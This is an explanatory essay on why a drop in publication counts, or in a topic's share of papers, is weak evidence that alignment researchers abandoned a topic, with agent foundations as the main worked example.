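# Why a fall in publication counts does not show that an alignment topic was abandoned

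## What a publication count measures and what abandonment means

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. People often count papers to see where the field is heading. The count for a topic sometimes falls because researchers gave the topic up, but it can also fall for other reasons. People tend to assume that the topic was abandoned, even though the count measures papers and not researchers' plans.

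Alignment research is hard to count because it appears in many places. Some of it comes out as conference papers, and some as preprints on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. A good deal appears only as posts on two discussion websites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. AI companies also publish reports and system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. OpenAI's system cards run to about 60 pages and hold much of the company's public safety work, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The review is a yearly list of who is working on what in technical AI safety, and its compilers spend only about two hours on each entry. Someone who searches only conference proceedings will miss the work in these system cards.

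Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and rational decisions are, meant to support alignment. A typical question is whether an agent that can rewrite its own code would keep its original goals. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that the topic fell from 17.6% to 0.6% of the safety papers it counted. That drop alone does not show that researchers abandoned agent foundations.

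### How people count a topic

A topic is a problem that researchers work on, not the name they give it or the method they use. Its publication count is the number of papers or posts on it that a given search finds for a given period. To get a count, someone chooses a corpus (the set of documents to count from), usually with the help of an index (a database or list for finding documents). They then search the corpus for certain words, or classify every document in it, and sort the results by year.

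Silva and Oduro collected the 69,344 main-track papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and dropped 54 that lacked a usable abstract. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to exactly one class: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro supplied the class definitions, which they call "our main design decision". Under their definition, the model classed 2,182 papers as safety. It could easily have classed a paper proving an agent foundations theorem as general machine learning if the abstract discussed decision theory but not risk, and the corpus excluded Alignment Forum posts. These limits matter little in a study of the absence of anti-Black harm from safety research, but they matter to anyone who uses the count for another purpose.

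Researchers who map other fields work in much the same way, and some are cautious about inferring decline. For *Mapping the Structure and Evolution of Software Testing Research*, Salahirad, Gay and Mohammadi (2021) searched Scopus for the phrase "software testing", cleaned the 57,233 results down to 49,802, and calculated the average publication date for each author-chosen keyword. An old average date suggested fading interest. But a topic with ten papers every year from 1991 to 2020 has an average date of about 2005, which would put it in their oldest group of keywords (those averaging before June 2011) even though its output never fell. Salahirad and colleagues flagged random testing and requirements-based testing as possibly in decline, but they hesitated to call the topics "dying" or solved, and noted that new techniques or application areas might revive interest.

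A publication count also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. The *Shallow review* had about 200 links in 2023, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. *Methodology*, the review's account of its procedure, attributes the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field. It estimates that growth at around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into 360. Most of the other 440 presumably came from the search, since in 2025 the team ran a scraper over more than 3,000 candidate links and then went through the filtered results by hand. If the team had less time the following year, the count could just as easily fall.

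Even a complete count of publications would not show how many people work on a topic. Arb Research estimates the size of many lines of work in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. It estimates that capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, have more than 100 FTE, and it lists 34 outputs for them. It gives the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents close in spirit to agent foundations, 3 FTE and six outputs. The agenda therefore has two listed outputs per FTE, while capability evaluations have at most about a third of one. The lists are selective and the ratios are rough, but they differ too much for anyone to infer the number of people from the number of outputs.

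### What abandonment means

Abandonment means that a community has stopped working on a problem, under any name and in any venue, and does not intend to resume. A claim of abandonment is hardly worth arguing about unless it specifies the community, the problem, and how long the work has stopped.

Whether a topic has been abandoned depends on who counts as the community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on agent foundations, announced in June 2024 that its Agent Foundations team would leave (MIRI, 2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leadership had abandoned the topic, or come close to it, but the wider group of agent foundations researchers had not, since the team left "to continue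 their work as independent researchers". Arb Research still had an entry for agent foundations in 2025, with ten outputs. According to Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, the organisers expected about 35 people at a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series.

Closing a team is equally weak evidence that a large company has abandoned a topic. MIRI also reported in 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which the company had launched a year earlier to solve alignment within four years. In 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to that team, but it did find an alignment team at OpenAI, several other safety teams, and 13 outputs.

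The *Shallow review* sorts the field by research agenda, a line of work held together by similar aims, methods or people, often across several organisations. An agenda can break up when its leader moves on, while others continue to work on the problem. The compilers also change the categories. In *Methodology*, they describe how they split some agendas and merged others, and they expect to adapt the scheme again in coming years. An entry may therefore disappear from the next edition only because the categories changed.

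Philosophers of science have already debated how long to wait before giving up on a research programme. Imre Lakatos argued that scientists could shelve a programme once a rival explained more, but he also held that a programme lagging badly might still recover. Paul Feyerabend replied that such a standard has force only with a time limit, and that a declining programme might always recover after the limit ran out. Barseghyan and Shaw (2017) reconstruct the exchange in *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates on Scientific Change?* Neither man gave a number of years, and there probably isn't a right one. This is a reason to define abandonment by intention and not by the length of a silence, since a topic declared abandoned after a fixed period might revive two years later. Defining it this way makes abandonment harder to establish, because intentions leave fewer traces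 than papers do.

Several other changes are easy to mistake for abandonment. A topic's share, its count divided by the count of all papers in the corpus for the same period, can fall because other topics grow. In dormancy, work has paused but may resume, for instance when better tools arrive. In supersession, researchers drop a method because they think another works better on the same problem. Pure random testing of software seems to be a partial example, since Salahirad and colleagues observe that semi-random methods have supplanted it to some extent.

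Absorption is harder to spot because the ideas continue inside a larger or newer topic and lose only their separate name. *After Kuhn*, a set of lecture notes on the philosophy of science, gives an example. In 1824 Sadi Carnot explained heat engines by treating heat as a fluid, caloric, which does work when it "falls" from a hot place to a cold one. Physicists later came to understand heat as the motion of particles instead, but they kept Carnot's theory of engines as part of the new physics. A count of papers on caloric would have shown a collapse even though physicists still used Carnot's theory.

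### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

People who abandon a theory may stop accepting it, which means treating it as if it were true, or stop pursuing it, which means working on it. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in 1977, and Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis at Durham University, credits him with the first discussion in print under those names. Laudan wanted to answer the charge that scientists are irrational to take up theories with less evidence than their rivals. His answer was that it isn't irrational if they merely pursue such theories. He proposed that scientists should accept the theory with the greatest total problem-solving power and pursue the one that is currently solving new problems fastest.

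Pursuit includes much of ordinary scientific work. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) quotes a list by the philosopher Peter Achinstein that includes stating an idea precisely, relating it to other ideas, applying it to new areas, and drawing out and testing its consequences. Achinstein deliberately left belief off the list. According to Barseghyan and Shaw, the opposite of pursuit is neglect, when nobody works on elaborating a theory, while the opposite of acceptance is rejection, which is possible only if the community once accepted the theory. Their example of pursuit without acceptance is string theory, which physicists work on without accepting any version of it.

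To abandon a topic is to stop pursuing it. In the MIRI case, Soares and Yudkowsky said they judged that the work would not become useful in time, not that the team's theorems were false or its questions bad. Duerr and Fischer likewise treat decisions about pursuit as weighing expected gains against costs. Someone who expects to have more time could look at the same theorems and continue the work.

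Laudan's distinction needs one adjustment here, because he was writing about theories and research traditions, whereas a topic is a problem. A community can completely neglect one theory of rational choice and still pursue the problem of rational choice with another.

Researchers can also pursue a topic without publishing on it. Lakatos allowed that scientists might rationally stick to a degenerating programme, though "mostly only in private", and wanted journal editors to refuse their papers. If editors had done so, the programme's publication count would have dropped to zero while people were still working on it. Some alignment researchers also work without publishing. The *Shallow review* explains in *Methodology* that it lists agendas with no public output that year separately from a "Graveyard" of inactive ones, and that its compilers checked with the people involved in most cases.

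### Four invented cases

A problem is abandoned only if it is still open when people stop working on it and do not intend to resume. Suppose a dozen people work on a formal problem about self-modifying agents. One of them solves it by proving a theorem, the others check the proof, and the yearly count drops from fifteen papers to one. They have stopped and do not intend to resume, but only because the problem is solved. Nyrup recounts a related point made by Ernan McMullin in 1976, that a well-established theory may offer little further work because most of its promise has already been fulfilled. A theorem can also settle the formal problem but leave open the practical one that motivated it. If everyone then stops work for good, they have abandoned the practical problem.

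Suppose that forty papers a year use a certain technique for detecting when a model is lying. Someone shows that the technique fails on newer models, and two years later only five papers use it. Most of the researchers are still working on lie detection, but with a different technique. A search for the old technique's name would show a collapse, while a good search for the problem would show hardly any change. The old technique has been superseded, provided that the new one addresses the same problem. If the new one catches only clumsy lies, and researchers originally hoped to catch skilful ones, the whole community may have abandoned the original problem without publishing any less.

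In the third case, eight researchers plan an experiment and find that existing models are too weak for the result to mean anything. They say so in a joint post, list what a suitable model would have to be able to do, and turn to other work. The publication count is zero for the next three years. This is an unusually clear case of dormancy, because the researchers wrote down the condition for returning. That condition also partly answers Feyerabend's complaint, since the arrival of suitable models serves as a time limit. If none of the eight has returned a year or two after such models arrive, their stated intention no longer counts for much, and the verdict should change to abandonment.

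In the last and hardest case, twenty people work on a topic. Nineteen leave for other jobs and say they will not be back, while the twentieth keeps working on it and publishes one post every other year. The alignment research community as a whole has not abandoned the topic, because one of its members is still working on it. The nineteen have abandoned it, and so has any organisation whose entire team was among them. Counting a topic as abandoned once some threshold is passed, say nine in ten people leaving, would hide the most useful fact, which is that somebody stayed. Some real agendas are not much bigger than this. In its entry on brain-like AGI safety, which looks for the brain circuits behind human social instincts, Arb Research names a single researcher, Steve Byrnes, and estimates the whole agenda at one to five FTE.

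## Why a falling count is weak evidence by itself

Someone who infers from a falling count that researchers abandoned a topic is making a longer argument than it seems. Written out in full, it goes like this:

- The publication count for the topic fell.
- The count tracks the amount of work on the topic.
- So the amount of work fell.
- So researchers abandoned the topic.

A graph of papers per year can show that fewer papers were published. Concluding that the topic was abandoned also requires evidence that the count tracks the amount of work being done, and separate evidence that a decline in work amounts to abandonment.

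That last step fails if even one person carries on, or if those who stopped have solved the problem or only paused. A short gap in publishing doesn't even show that a researcher has stopped. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, cite a 1975 finding that typically fewer than half of the authors who publish in one year publish again the next.

*The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research* (Martin, 1996) distinguishes scientific activity (the people, money and equipment that go into research) from scientific production (the results). Martin considers publication counts a reasonable measure of production, but whether a topic has been abandoned depends on activity. Counts also depend on factors such as an employer's publishing practices and how much papers matter for promotion. Martin warns against assuming that these influences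 are small, or that they are random and cancel out over large samples or long periods, so counting more papers over more years doesn't solve the problem.

A measure can also identify big topics fairly well without reliably showing which ones are shrinking. Klavans and Boyack sorted 58 million documents into 91,726 topics and gave each topic a prominence score based on citations, page views and the standing of its journals. Prominence alone explained about 37% of the variation in later US funding between topics. But past funding alone explained 70.1%, and adding prominence raised that only to 71.3%. Klavans and Boyack concede that the link between prominence and changes in funding is much less clear. Prominence isn't a publication count and funding isn't the same as work, so the study supports caution about falling publication counts only by analogy.

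### From researchers to a count

Several things have to happen before a researcher's work adds one to a publication count. The researcher has to finish something and release it, an index has to include it, and whoever is counting has to recognise that it belongs to the topic. As a formula:

Publication count = researcher-years × finished results per researcher-year × fraction released × fraction indexed by the date of counting × fraction recognised as on topic

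A researcher-year is one person working full time on the topic for a year, and a finished result is enough material for one paper or post. Each fraction applies to what remains after the previous step, so the fraction indexed is a fraction of the released papers, not of all results.

The invented example below keeps the number of researchers and their productivity constant.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
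|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 20 | 20 |
| Finished results per researcher-year | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fraction released | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fraction indexed by the date of counting | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fraction recognised as on topic | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Publication count | 19.4 | 4.5 |

The twenty researchers finish thirty results in both years. In the earlier year they release 24, of which the index includes 21.6 by the time someone counts, and the search finds 19.4. By the later year some of the twenty have moved to companies that publish less, so the group releases only 15. The index includes 9 of those so far, and the search misses half of the 9 because they use a new name for the topic. The count has fallen from 19.4 to 4.5, or by 77%, although nobody has left the topic.

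None of the three changes alone would have halved the count. The count would have fallen to 12.2 if only the fraction released had changed, to 13.0 if only the fraction indexed had, and to 10.8 if only the fraction recognised had. Someone who considered these explanations one at a time could reject each as too small and wrongly conclude that people had left.

Publication counts also depend on how many papers each researcher writes, and language models may be raising that number. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, report that scientists who start drafting manuscripts with these models go on to produce between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet dispute the size of the effect in a reply also titled *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, because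 the original study dated each scientist's adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged. A month with many papers is more likely to include a flagged one, so this method would show a gain even if the models had no effect. If productivity did rise by half, a topic could lose a third of its researchers without any change in its count, so neither a steady count nor a falling one reliably shows whether researchers have left.

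The formula is true by definition, so it is useful for listing what could change a publication count, but it is a poor way to calculate the number of researchers. A similar calculation has caused problems in ornithology. *A Review of the Population Estimation Approach of the North American Landbird Conservation Plan* (Thogmartin, Howe and colleagues, 2006) examined a scheme that multiplied roadside bird counts by correction factors to estimate populations. One factor depended on the square of the distance at which an observer could detect the species. Assuming a distance of 200 metres instead of 400 quadrupled the estimated population, and assuming 80 metres multiplied it by 25. The reviewers suspected that this correction was both the most important and the most uncertain. Guessing what fraction of alignment results companies release, then using that guess to estimate the number of researchers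 from the publication count, carries a similar risk.

### Why a constant blind spot cannot cause a fall

Wildlife ecologists use a shorter version of the formula. In a 2001 paper quoted in the blog post *On Indices of Population Abundance*, Anderson writes the count as c = pN, where N is the number of animals and p is the probability of detecting each one. For papers, N is the number of finished results, and p is the product of the fractions released, indexed and recognised. The ratio between the counts for two years is then:

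c₂/c₁ = (p₂/p₁) × (N₂/N₁)

If p stays the same, p₂/p₁ equals 1 and the count falls exactly as fast as N does, however small p is.

According to Klavans and Boyack, the specialised database CAB Abstracts holds well over twice as many documents about rice as the big citation databases do, so a count from one of the big databases misses more than half of the rice papers. But if that database covers the same proportion every year, a halving of its count still means that the number of rice papers halved.

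In the invented example too, the percentage fall doesn't depend on the share of relevant papers the search recognises, as long as that share stays constant. If the search had always recognised only 30% of them, the earlier count would have been 6.5 instead of 19.4. If fifteen of the twenty researchers then left and nothing else changed, the count would drop to 1.6, a fall of 75%, the same as with a perfect search.

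If most alignment work never appears at conferences, a topic with a low count may not be small, but that doesn't explain why its count fell. Anyone who blames a hidden factor for the fall has to show that the factor changed, and by enough. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* documents a change at one organisation, announcing that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". But for secrecy alone to produce the 77% fall in the table, the fraction of work released would have to drop from 0.8 to below 0.19, and a general impression that companies have become more secretive is not evidence of a drop that large.

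Without this rule, nobody could establish a decline. Thogmartin and colleagues note that critics can attack any analysis of such counts by postulating different detection rates. Postulating a difference takes no work, whereas real changes in publishing often leave traces, such as a new policy, venue or name.

The rule is easy to misapply because p can change even when the search stays the same. Suppose a search covers only conference papers, and a group that used to publish at conferences starts posting on the Alignment Forum. A larger share of the work is now in forum posts, which the search never covered, so p has fallen.

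People leaving can also change p, the share of results that are released. If ten academics release all their results, ten company researchers release a fifth of theirs, and each person finishes one result a year, together they release twelve papers a year. If all the academics leave, the count drops to two, a fall of 83%, although the amount of work has fallen by only half.

Anyone who infers a decline from a count must also justify assuming that p stayed constant. Anderson complained that many ecologists assume this across times, places and observers without checking. *Estimating Bird Abundance: Making Methods Work* (2008) recommends designing surveys so that the assumption is reasonable, and warns that new observers, thicker vegetation or more traffic noise can undermine it. Running the same search on the same corpus for every year gives the assumption at least some support, but comparing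 two editions of a reading list gives it very little if the compilers searched much harder for one of them.

### How much a halved count should change the estimate

How far a halved count should raise the probability of abandonment depends mostly on how often counts halve for topics that people are still working on. Imagine 100 topics, of which researchers have abandoned 20. Before anyone looks at the counts, a topic picked at random has a 20% chance of being one of those 20. This is the prior probability. Now suppose that the count halves for 90% of the abandoned topics and for 30% of the others, because of publishing habits, indexing, naming or chance. That makes 18 abandoned topics and 24 active ones with halved counts. If someone picks one of these 42 topics, the probability that it is an abandoned one is 18 out of 42, or 43%. In the usual notation of Bayes' theorem:

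P(abandoned | halved) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The halving more than doubles the probability that the topic was abandoned, but the topic is still more likely to be active, so the halving is only weak evidence of abandonment.

Suppose someone then checks whether researchers have started withholding results, whether the index is out of date, and whether the topic has a new name, and finds none of these. If only 5% of active topics would show a halved count and pass these checks, while 90% of abandoned topics still would, then 18 abandoned topics and 4 active ones remain, and the probability of abandonment rises to 82%. The count has not changed, so the whole increase comes from ruling out other explanations.

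Arguing that abandonment is certain to make the count fall strengthens the evidence far less. If the chance of a fall rose from 90% to 100% for abandoned topics and stayed at 30% for active ones, the probability of abandonment would rise only from 43% to 45%.

All these figures are invented, and the results depend heavily on the prior. If researchers had abandoned only 5 topics in 100, a halved count would raise the probability of abandonment to 14%, and the successful checks would then raise it to 49%. Someone who thinks alignment researchers rarely give up on a problem completely should therefore remain unsure even after a fairly careful investigation.

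In the original example, 58 topics have counts that did not halve, and only 2 of them are abandoned, so such a topic has about a 3% chance of being abandoned. Under these assumptions, a count that did not halve is much better evidence that researchers still work on a topic than a halved count is that they abandoned it.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The history of this slogan suggests that it does not settle the matter, even though a falling count is an absence of papers. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer traces the earliest known use of the exact words to 1895, in a dispute about foreign boulders scattered across England. Most geologists thought that glaciers had carried them there. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors, and asked where to find the ridge of debris that such a large glacier should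 have left at its front. Thomas Sheppard replied that somebody had already identified a possible ridge, and that the ice sheet might have existed even without one. He credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

Two years later Bell argued from absence himself. A rival theory held that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped boulders as it melted. Bell answered that the sea would have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country", and that hardly any existed. His two positions are reasonably consistent, although Brewer says that Bell violated his own phrase. A sea covering a whole country would leave marks almost everywhere, so their absence is much stronger evidence than the absence of a ridge, which might not survive even where there had been a glacier.

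The slogan is wrong as a general rule. Yudkowsky explains in an essay on Read the Sequences that the probability of a hypothesis before an observation is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result. In the example with 100 topics, the probability of abandonment is 43% if the count halves, which happens 42% of the time, and about 3% if it doesn't, which happens 58% of the time. The weighted average is the prior, 20%, so if one result raises the probability above 20%, the other has to lower it below 20%. If new papers are evidence of continuing work, then missing papers have to be some evidence against it.

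The more confidently one expected papers, the stronger the evidence from their absence. Brewer credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with working this out in Bayesian terms. When evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway, ignoring its absence does little harm. If a company team has never published anything, another year without papers is almost no evidence of a change. If a university group publishes ten papers a year for a decade and then none for three years, something has probably happened to it. Even a long absence can mislead, though. Palaeontologists thought that the coelacanth, a fish missing from the fossil record since the Cretaceous, was extinct until somebody caught a live one near South Africa in 1938.

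Brewer also argues that scientists may treat an absence as evidence even when they had little reason to expect a trace, because doing so gives them other hypotheses to test. For example, geologists who think a missing type of rock once existed have to say what destroyed it. A falling count can be useful in the same way. If someone says a topic looks abandoned, those who disagree have a reason to point to the new name, the new venue or the unpublished work. That justifies investigating the fall, but not raising the 43% before anyone has done so.

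### The case for counting papers

The obvious alternative to counting papers is to ask researchers, but they have a poor record of judging declining topics. Martin writes that peer review has worked well for choosing between new areas but is "far less satisfactory" at identifying declining ones. Researchers' own prospects may depend on the verdict, and none of them has complete information. They also have a reason to remember a topic as hopeless if they left it and promising if they stayed. A publication count is harder to distort than these memories because someone else can repeat it.

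Silva and Oduro checked a count by having a second language model, from a different family, reclassify samples of the papers that the first had classified. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The second stage asked whether the ethics or safety concern was central enough for the paper to stay in the study, and agreement fell to 85% and kappa to 0.46. Some questions are vaguer than others, but figures like these show readers which parts of a count are shaky, and interviews rarely come with them.

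Counts also take little effort to collect, which matters to anyone comparing dozens of topics. Johnson (2008) makes a similar case for simple bird counts in *In Defense of Indices*. More rigorous methods suit intensive studies of a few species but are not generally practical for broad surveys of many. Johnson welcomes criticism of thoughtless counting but objects to the "wholesale rejection" of counts. The same reasoning seems right for alignment, since one person could interview everyone working on a small topic but could hardly interview everyone in the field every year.

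A fall in the count can be strong evidence of a real decline in work if it is large, lasts for years, appears in every channel and comes from a search whose methods have not changed. Size matters because several small changes can combine to produce a noticeable fall. If the fractions of work released, indexed and recognised each drop by 7%, the count falls by about 20%, and hardly anyone would notice the causes. For the count to fall by 90% through equal drops, each fraction would have to drop by more than half, which would be hard to miss. Duration matters because a low count in one year may be due to chance or late papers. A publication delay cannot keep the count low for a decade unless the delay keeps growing.

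It helps to look at every channel because conference papers, preprints and forum posts go missing for different reasons. If all three become scarce at once, a slow index or a change at one conference is unlikely to be the cause. Brewer reports a similar argument by the geologist Robert Stern about three kinds of rock that Stern takes as signs of plate tectonics. All three are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Stern argues that erosion of older rocks is not the main reason, because erosion affects the three kinds differently, yet their frequencies rise and fall together.

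Brewer notes the possible objection that some other process might have destroyed all three kinds of rock equally. Secrecy could similarly reduce every kind of publication, since a company that stops releasing its research stops producing conference papers, preprints and forum posts together. A fall in every channel is therefore good evidence against an indexing problem, but much weaker evidence that work isn't being withheld.

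Stable methods are the easiest condition to check. Silva and Oduro used the same definitions and the same two-stage procedure for all six years. They also collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings. Including that year could have produced a drop caused only by the date of the search. These precautions make the years fairly comparable within the ten conferences they covered, but they don't account for work that moved elsewhere. Even a fall that meets all these conditions doesn't show whether the people who stopped intend to return. That requires other evidence, such as their own statements and their current work.

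## When the share falls but the number of papers does not

Many claims that a topic is declining refer to its share of research rather than its publication count. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), for example, classifies 150 AI topics as rising, stable or declining by each topic's share of research. A topic with steady output can therefore be classified as declining only because other topics grew.

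Agent foundations is an example from alignment research. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared" between 2020 and 2025, as its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. But their figures imply that the ten conferences they studied published about six papers on it in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

### From shares to papers

In the first stage of their classification, Silva and Oduro instructed the language model to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, which gave 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second stage, a related model scored how central safety was to each paper, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the primary goal). They dropped the 990 papers that scored 1, and the model assigned each of the remaining 2,182 to one of 19 subdomains, including agent foundations.

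Silva and Oduro give yearly totals for safety papers, 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, but report agent foundations papers only as a percentage of those totals, 17.6% in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025. Only one whole number of papers fits each percentage. The 2020 figure is six papers, since five would be 14.7% and seven would be 20.6%. The 2025 figure is eight, since seven would round to 0.5% and nine to 0.7%. Silva and Oduro count 37 agent foundations papers over the six years, which leaves 23 for 2021 to 2024, or just under six a year.

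| | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations papers (calculated) | 6 | 8 | up 33% |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times as many |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times as many |
| Agent foundations as a share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% | down 96% |
| Agent foundations as a share of all accepted papers | 0.086% | 0.040% | down 54% |

If c is the topic's count, T the total and s the share, then:

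s₂/s₁ = (c₂/c₁) ÷ (T₂/T₁)

For agent foundations this is 1.33 ÷ 37.7, or about 0.035, which gives the 96% fall. The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences rose, so the whole fall in share comes from the growth of other safety research. To keep its 17.6% share, the topic would have needed 226 papers in 2025.

The size of the fall also depends on which total is used. The topic's share of all accepted papers fell by only about half, because the conferences grew much less than safety research did. Someone could truthfully describe the same 14 papers as a rise of a third or as a near disappearance.

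Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, also lost share. Together with monitoring, a small neighbouring topic, it fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%. By the same calculation, the number of papers on the two topics rose from 19 to 417, so the smaller share does not mean that researchers abandoned interpretability.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a study posted on LessWrong in 2026, logs events such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Foundations and strategy, a family of topics that includes agent foundations, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. But the first period has only nine events and the last has 82, so the number of events in this family only fell from about six to about five. The last period also covers two and a half years rather than nine, so the yearly rate rose. That rise isn't reliable either, because the author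 searched recent years more thoroughly and warns that the log reflects how much got recorded.

The same thing happens outside safety research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts papers at five large AI conferences. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, the number of papers on neural machine translation has been roughly flat since 2022. ACL grew from 1,651 papers in 2022 to 4,547 in 2025, so translation's share must have fallen by nearly two-thirds.

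### How much six papers can show

The 2020 share is based on six papers out of 34, so one more or one fewer would have moved it by about three percentage points. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of a proportion's uncertainty, runs from about 8% to 34%. Silva and Oduro warn that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers, such as 2020.

The fall in share is still too large to be explained by chance. For eight out of 1,282, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.2%, far below the range for 2020. The size of the fall is much less certain. If the 2025 share is 0.6%, the fall would be 13-fold from a starting share of 8% and 54-fold from one of 34%.

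The counts are uncertain too, and six and eight are too close together to establish growth. If each year's count varies randomly around an underlying rate of publication, these two are compatible with anything from a 60% fall in that rate to a rise to more than four times its old level. The underlying rate may not have held steady, but the counts don't show the collapse that the percentages suggest.

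None of these intervals accounts for classification errors. When Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat the classification, the two models agreed on the broad group of subdomains for 85% of the papers compared. The counts are so small that removing three wrongly included papers from 2025 would turn the apparent rise into a fall.

### What the ten conferences leave out

Silva and Oduro left out forum posts, journals, preprints, company reports, workshop papers, dataset and benchmark tracks, and Findings papers, which language-processing conferences publish outside their main programme. Agent foundations researchers could have doubled or halved their output on the Alignment Forum without changing the count.

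Paper counts from these conferences can also be a poor measure of activity on other topics. Among the 2,182 safety papers, Silva and Oduro found three on model organisms, AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. They found 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like building a weapon, and two on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of models that might be working against their users.

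All three areas are active. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists five notable works on model organisms and deception between January 2024 and June 2025, more than the ten conferences' total for model organisms over six years. Arb Research lists evaluations of autonomy, of biological and chemical weapons knowledge, and of scheming as separate agendas in 2025, and names researchers or funders for each. Someone who relied on the conference count would conclude that hardly anyone works on these problems.

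The exclusions don't affect every topic equally. People who evaluate models often produce benchmarks, which may go to one of the excluded tracks, while much alignment theory appears on forums. A topic's share of this corpus can therefore differ a lot from its share of all alignment research. But leaving out the same venues every year can't cause a fall unless work moves into or out of them.

### How definitions move counts

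A topic's share depends on what counts as safety research as well as what counts as the topic. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a much broader definition than Silva and Oduro did. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including Findings papers and some workshops, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main contribution was in another area, which left 6,442.

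Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on the papers they could match. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage classed only 27.3% as safety. It put 31.0% under reliability and explanation, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics. The classifications agreed far more on ethics, at 81.1%. Most of the disagreement is systematic. For instance, Roytburg and Miller count work on making narrow image classifiers robust as safety, while Silva and Oduro restrict safety to highly capable systems.

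The narrow definition helps to explain why agent foundations started with such a high share. If a broader definition had included 125 safety papers in 2020 instead of 34, the same six papers would have made up less than 5% of the total, and the later decline in share would have looked much less dramatic.

Definitions can also exclude papers on the topic itself. Roytburg and Miller's published keywords include "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and "shutdown problem", but not "decision theory". A paper on decision theory that used none of their keywords would not have reached the language model. When they tested the keywords on 75 known safety papers, the filter caught about 91%. But they had drawn those papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so the filter may well catch a smaller share of less familiar work.

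The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, also defines AI safety broadly, including robustness, explainability and bias. But according to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research are less likely to qualify, and ETO's rule is to leave out papers whose relevance to AI is unclear. Agent foundations papers often do this kind of abstract work, so a definition that admits far more papers overall could still admit fewer on agent foundations.

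In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by the risk they address. The largest group deals with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour. The two papers they chose to represent the smallest group concern corrigibility and agents that can modify their own code, both typical agent foundations questions. Agent foundations therefore looks marginal in a corpus like this one even without a decline.

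Comparisons over time are more reliable when every count uses the same definition. *A genealogy of AI safety* at first included the bare word "interpretability" in its arXiv search, which brought in many general machine learning papers. Removing the word cut the count severalfold. Anyone who compared an earlier year's count from the first search with a later year's count from the second could have mistaken the difference for a collapse in interpretability research. With the narrower search applied to every year, the count rises from about 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

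### Whose papers they are

Whether a particular organisation seems to have left a topic can depend on how papers are credited. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a tracker published in 2026, covers 55,794 papers from three of the largest machine learning conferences and classes 2,328 as safety. It credits these papers to organisations in two ways. When it credits only the organisation that appears to have led the work, the top three are MATS (a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors) with 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it credits every organisation with an author on the paper, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

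Google DeepMind therefore has about two and a half times as many papers under one rule as under the other. If its researchers stopped leading projects on a topic but kept co-authoring papers with fellows and students, a count by lead organisation could fall to zero while they were still working on it. The tracker also assigned leadership more generously to non-corporate organisations than to companies, which raised Mila's total in particular. A ranking like this is poor evidence of which organisations care most about safety, and a change in rank is even weaker evidence that one of them has given up on it.

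### Is a collapsing share a kind of abandonment?

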